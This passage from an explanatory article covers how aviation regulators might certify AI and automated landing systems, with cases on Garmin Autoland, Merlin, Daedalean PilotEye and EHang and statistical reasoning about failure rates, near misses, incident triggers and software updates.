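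By mid-October, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had Garmin Autoland, but it had only one recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

### Why an emergency system needs less evidence

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and that the system fails on 1 in 1,000 uses. The combined rate is

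1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion flight hours

The developer only has to demonstrate the second figure, which takes 3,000 landings without a failure by the 3/*n* formula. The developer could fly some of these landings and simulate the rest.

Regulators don't allow this reasoning for ordinary automatic landing, where each landing must meet the full standard no matter how rarely the airline uses the system. The treatment differs because a pilot can land by hand instead of using ordinary automatic landing, while passengers whose pilot is incapacitated usually can't land the aircraft themselves.

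The calculation leaves out unwanted activations. Suppose the system takes control unnecessarily once in 100,000 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of these activations causes a fatal accident, perhaps because it happens just after take-off. That would be one fatal accident in 100 million hours, ten times the rate from failures in real emergencies. This rate would use up the whole limit for a catastrophic failure on a small aircraft in the PC-12's class.

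The system would still make passengers much safer. If nobody else on board could land the aircraft, pilot incapacitation alone would cause a fatal accident once in a million hours, about 90 times as often as both risks from the system combined. But the developer can't use that benefit to excuse unwanted activations, because each failure condition has to meet its own limit.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that whatever disables the pilot leaves the system working. A heart attack would leave it working, but an electrical fire could fill the cockpit with smoke and also damage the computers.

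### The first real activation

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. It suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet (7,000 metres), and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency Autoland system activated automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely, as described in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025).

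Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. It said they were ready to take over. But the synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation". The controller, who couldn't reach the crew, cleared the aircraft to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed.

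The landing shows that the system can work in difficult weather, outside tests and demonstrations. It provides almost no evidence about the failure rate, since even a system that failed on 95 per cent of uses would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding the first time. Real uses will also accumulate slowly. If each of the 2,500 aircraft flies 300 hours a year, the fleet flies 750,000 hours a year. At the illustrative rate of one incapacitation per million hours, the fleet would take 4,000 years to reach 3,000 real uses. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come mainly from tests and from rules that engineers can read.

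### Merlin's route through New Zealand

Merlin wants its system to fly the aircraft routinely, so it can't rely on emergencies being rare. It is seeking its first approval from New Zealand's civil aviation authority, for the Cessna Caravan, with the FAA taking part so that the United States can later recognize the result. The authority reviews the software in the four usual stages:

| Review | Completed | Subject |
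|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | The plan for developing and checking the software |
| Second | October 2025 | Roughly half of the flight control software |
| Third | August 2026 | Testing of the flight control computer and the automated communication system |
| Fourth | Not yet | Final compliance |

*Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in the third review, the authority examined whether Merlin had tested the software of these two components against its requirements. Merlin also closed an issue paper on the machine learning that interprets speech. Closing it means that the company and the authority have agreed on what evidence the learned component needs, not that the authority has approved the component.

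The speech component can affect the flight path because the communication system converts spoken instructions about heading, altitude and airspeed into commands for the flight control system. If the speech component transcribed "eight thousand feet" as "three thousand feet", the aircraft could descend towards high ground, even if the flight control computer worked perfectly. The controller might catch the mistake when the system read the instruction back, as controllers do with human pilots.

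The August review didn't certify the complete system, permit flights without a pilot or cover large aircraft. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) notes that Merlin hasn't explained how tests on a Caravan would count towards approval for an airliner-sized freighter, or said when it expects its first certificate. Merlin's competitor Reliable Robotics aims to have its own Caravan system approved in 2028. An operator on the ground handles the radio for that system, so the company doesn't have to show that a learned component understands speech.

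Merlin plans to start using its system on large cargo aircraft as a copilot beside a human safety pilot and to collect data for later approval, according to New Atlas' *Autonomous aviation system aims for pilot-free cargo aircraft*. If the safety pilot takes over, nobody knows how the flight would have ended otherwise. Engineers would make the system look too dangerous if they counted every such flight as a failure, but they would miss its mistakes if they counted every safe landing as a success. They can instead simulate each of these flights from the moment of the takeover to estimate what the system would have done.

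### Has EASA certified an AI traffic detector?

As of October 2026, EASA doesn't appear to have certified such a system. The leading candidate is Daedalean's PilotEye, which looks for other aircraft in camera images. AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, gives the example of a glider that sends out no position signal and descends unnoticed into the aircraft's path. PilotEye would alert the pilot in time to turn.

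The expected date of the first certification has slipped repeatedly. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA had a framework for certifying a first system that assists people in 2025. By June 2025 Daedalean had completed two of four software audits and expected certification by the end of the year, according to AIN (2025). According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager suggested early 2026. But in its paper for September 2026, EASA still describes AI assistance to aircrew as something aviation is exploring, and lists its recent AI work without mentioning a certified product.

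PilotEye is a much easier case than the cargo fleet's network because its developer is seeking Level C and a pilot who gets no warning can still look out of the window. Suppose pilots alone overlook 1 in 10 aircraft on a collision course and the detector misses 1 in 5. If the misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 50. If pilots with the detector look outside less and overlook 3 in 10, both will miss about 1 in 17, which is still better than having no detector. If they stop looking altogether, they will miss 1 in 5, twice as many as without the detector.

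### A pilotless aircraft already in service

China has approved a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, runs on batteries and has 16 propellers and two passenger seats. China's aviation authority certified the design in October 2023. In March 2025, it issued companies in Guangzhou and Hefei the first operating certificates for commercial passenger flights.

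The operating limits make the approval easier to justify. The aircraft has a range of about 30 kilometres and a top speed of about 130 kilometres an hour. It follows programmed routes while ground staff supervise it. The first operators received permission for sightseeing flights at approved sites. The operator can survey each route and landing place in advance, so the aircraft doesn't have to find an unfamiliar runway. But the passengers can't take over, so the operator has to rely on the aircraft's spare propellers, its automatic systems and the ground staff.

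This approval doesn't extend to an airliner, or even to an air taxi that flies between many sites in a European city. A sightseeing operator can cancel flights on windy days, but a transport service that did so would soon lose customers. Each wider use would need evidence for the new conditions.

### Ten clean years

Suppose the cargo fleet enters service with pilots watching and completes ten years, or one million landings, without a catastrophic landing error. The 3/*n* formula then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in a million landings. The allowance for the fleet's two-hour flights is two in a billion, so this limit is still 1,500 times too high. Under the FAA's stricter rule for landing, it is 3,000 times too high.

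The clean record covers the aircraft and pilots together. If the pilots corrected 50 errors during those ten years, the network alone would have a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000. An airline that moved its pilots to the ground could not use that record as evidence for the new arrangement.

### What near misses can add

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they seem to offer a faster way to estimate the accident rate. Suppose the cargo fleet's network misplaces the runway ten times in the million landings, and its independent safeguard catches all ten errors. The accident rate is

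rate of network errors × share that the safeguard misses

Engineers now have a rough measurement of the first factor, 1 in 100,000. For the second, the share of errors the safeguard misses, they have only ten successes, which show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no more than 26 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 2.6 in a million, only slightly lower than the 3 in a million from the clean record.

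This happens with any number of near misses. If there are *m* in *n* landings and none becomes an accident, the estimate is approximately

*m*/*n* × 3/*m* = 3/*n*

A near-miss record can support a claim of a lower accident rate only if engineers have separate evidence of how often a near miss becomes an accident. If they estimate that fraction from the same record, the number of near misses cancels out of the accident-rate calculation.

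Testing the safeguard on 30,000 artificial errors could provide that evidence. Engineers can use the ten real errors to check whether the artificial ones are realistic. If six of the ten happened when runway lights reflected off standing water, and no artificial error included standing water, engineers would need to repeat the tests.

Even then, ten errors can't represent every cause. A cause responsible for 1 in 100 of the network's errors has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the ten, and it might be the one that also defeats the safeguard. Unreported near misses would make the first factor too low.

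Near misses are more useful as a warning that something has changed. If the fleet is expected to have one network error a year, it would have four or more in a year by chance about once in 50 years. If the true rate had risen to five a year, it would have four or more in about three years out of four. Accidents alone could take decades to reveal the same change.

### What happens after an incident

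Suppose a cargo aircraft drifts to the left 60 metres above the ground, and the pilot takes over and goes around. The aircraft should have recorded the camera images, the network's position estimates, the position from satellite navigation and the pilot's actions. After uneventful landings, the airline also needs to compare the network's estimates with the aircraft's reconstructed path, since a record of takeovers alone would omit errors the pilot didn't notice.

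Existing reporting rules also apply to incidents involving AI. In the European Union, pilots have 72 hours to report an occurrence that could pose a significant safety risk, and their airline has another 72 hours to inform the authority. In the United States, a manufacturer must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they happened.

Suppose engineers reproduce the error from the recorded images and trace it to low sun on a wet runway. The airline could stop using the network in those conditions and keep using it in others. The regulator can make that restriction binding with an airworthiness directive, a legal order that can also ground every aircraft of the type.

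The developer and regulator should agree on triggers for action before service begins, when nobody is under pressure to keep the aircraft flying. For the cargo fleet, four network errors in a year could trigger an investigation, and a single error that got past the safeguard could trigger suspension of the network's use. A trigger based only on the network's total error rate could miss a fault confined to one airport, so the airline should also compare error rates across airports, seasons and weather conditions.

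The network may become less accurate at an airport that repaints its markings or installs brighter lights, even though its weights have not changed. EASA suggests that authorities ask developers how they will detect such changes outside the aircraft, along with cyber threats, misuse and declining performance.

### Controlling updates

Correcting the fault means retraining the network, which may create new faults. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA's first formal proposal would prevent safety-related systems from learning in service. Every aircraft could then carry a known version, and any change would have to go through the developer.

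The developer can test the new version on images from past landings. If each approach produced 600 images, the fleet's ten-year record would contain 600 million. At 1,000 images a second, one computer could process them in a week. Engineers would look for approaches that the old network handled correctly and the new one doesn't. They would have to keep these images out of the training set.

The new version could next run on aircraft in service without controlling anything, while the old version or the pilot lands the aircraft. This tests the real camera and computer as well as the network. The developer would then submit the results to the regulator, and after approval might install the update on ten aircraft before the other ninety. Ten aircraft make 10,000 landings a year, so by the 3/*n* formula a year without failures would rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. This stage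 would expose a badly faulty update but not a rare error.

Some changes need less review than others. The company approval that Ryan described, which lets Merlin sign off certain design changes, might suit a new mounting bracket for a radio. It would be less suitable for a retrained neural network used for landing, because nobody can tell from the new weights how the network's behaviour has changed.

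### Is it fair to release a system before proving its safety?

A staged release exposes people to a risk that nobody has measured. People who live under the flight path have no choice about taking that risk, unlike a safety pilot, who can refuse the job. Testing in remote areas puts fewer people at risk, but it moves the risk onto a few communities that may gain little from the system.

Defenders of early release reply that delay can also lead to deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND calculated that releasing self-driving cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so even a small improvement would prevent many deaths.

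The argument is much weaker for airliners because they are already so safe. At the current rate of about one fatal accident in 14 million hours, the cargo fleet would have one every 70 years. Delaying a perfect landing system by ten years would lead to about a seventh of an accident on average. Over the same ten years, a flawed system that caused one fatal accident in a million landings would cause an average of one. There would be a 37 per cent chance of no accident in that time, so the airline might not discover the flaw.

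The comparison favours early release for emergency autoland. On the illustrative figures above, the 2,500 aircraft would have seven or eight incapacitated pilots in ten years. Even a system that failed on 1 in 10 uses would save most of the people on those flights, provided it rarely took control unnecessarily.

Starting with a small fleet limits the total harm. If the cargo airline began with five aircraft and no safeguard, a network that made one catastrophic error in 100,000 landings would cause an accident about once in 20 years, compared with once a year in the full fleet of 100. But the pilots of those five aircraft would face the same risk on each landing as pilots in the full fleet. Before the first stage, the regulator therefore needs enough evidence to judge that this risk is acceptable for the people on board and on the ground.
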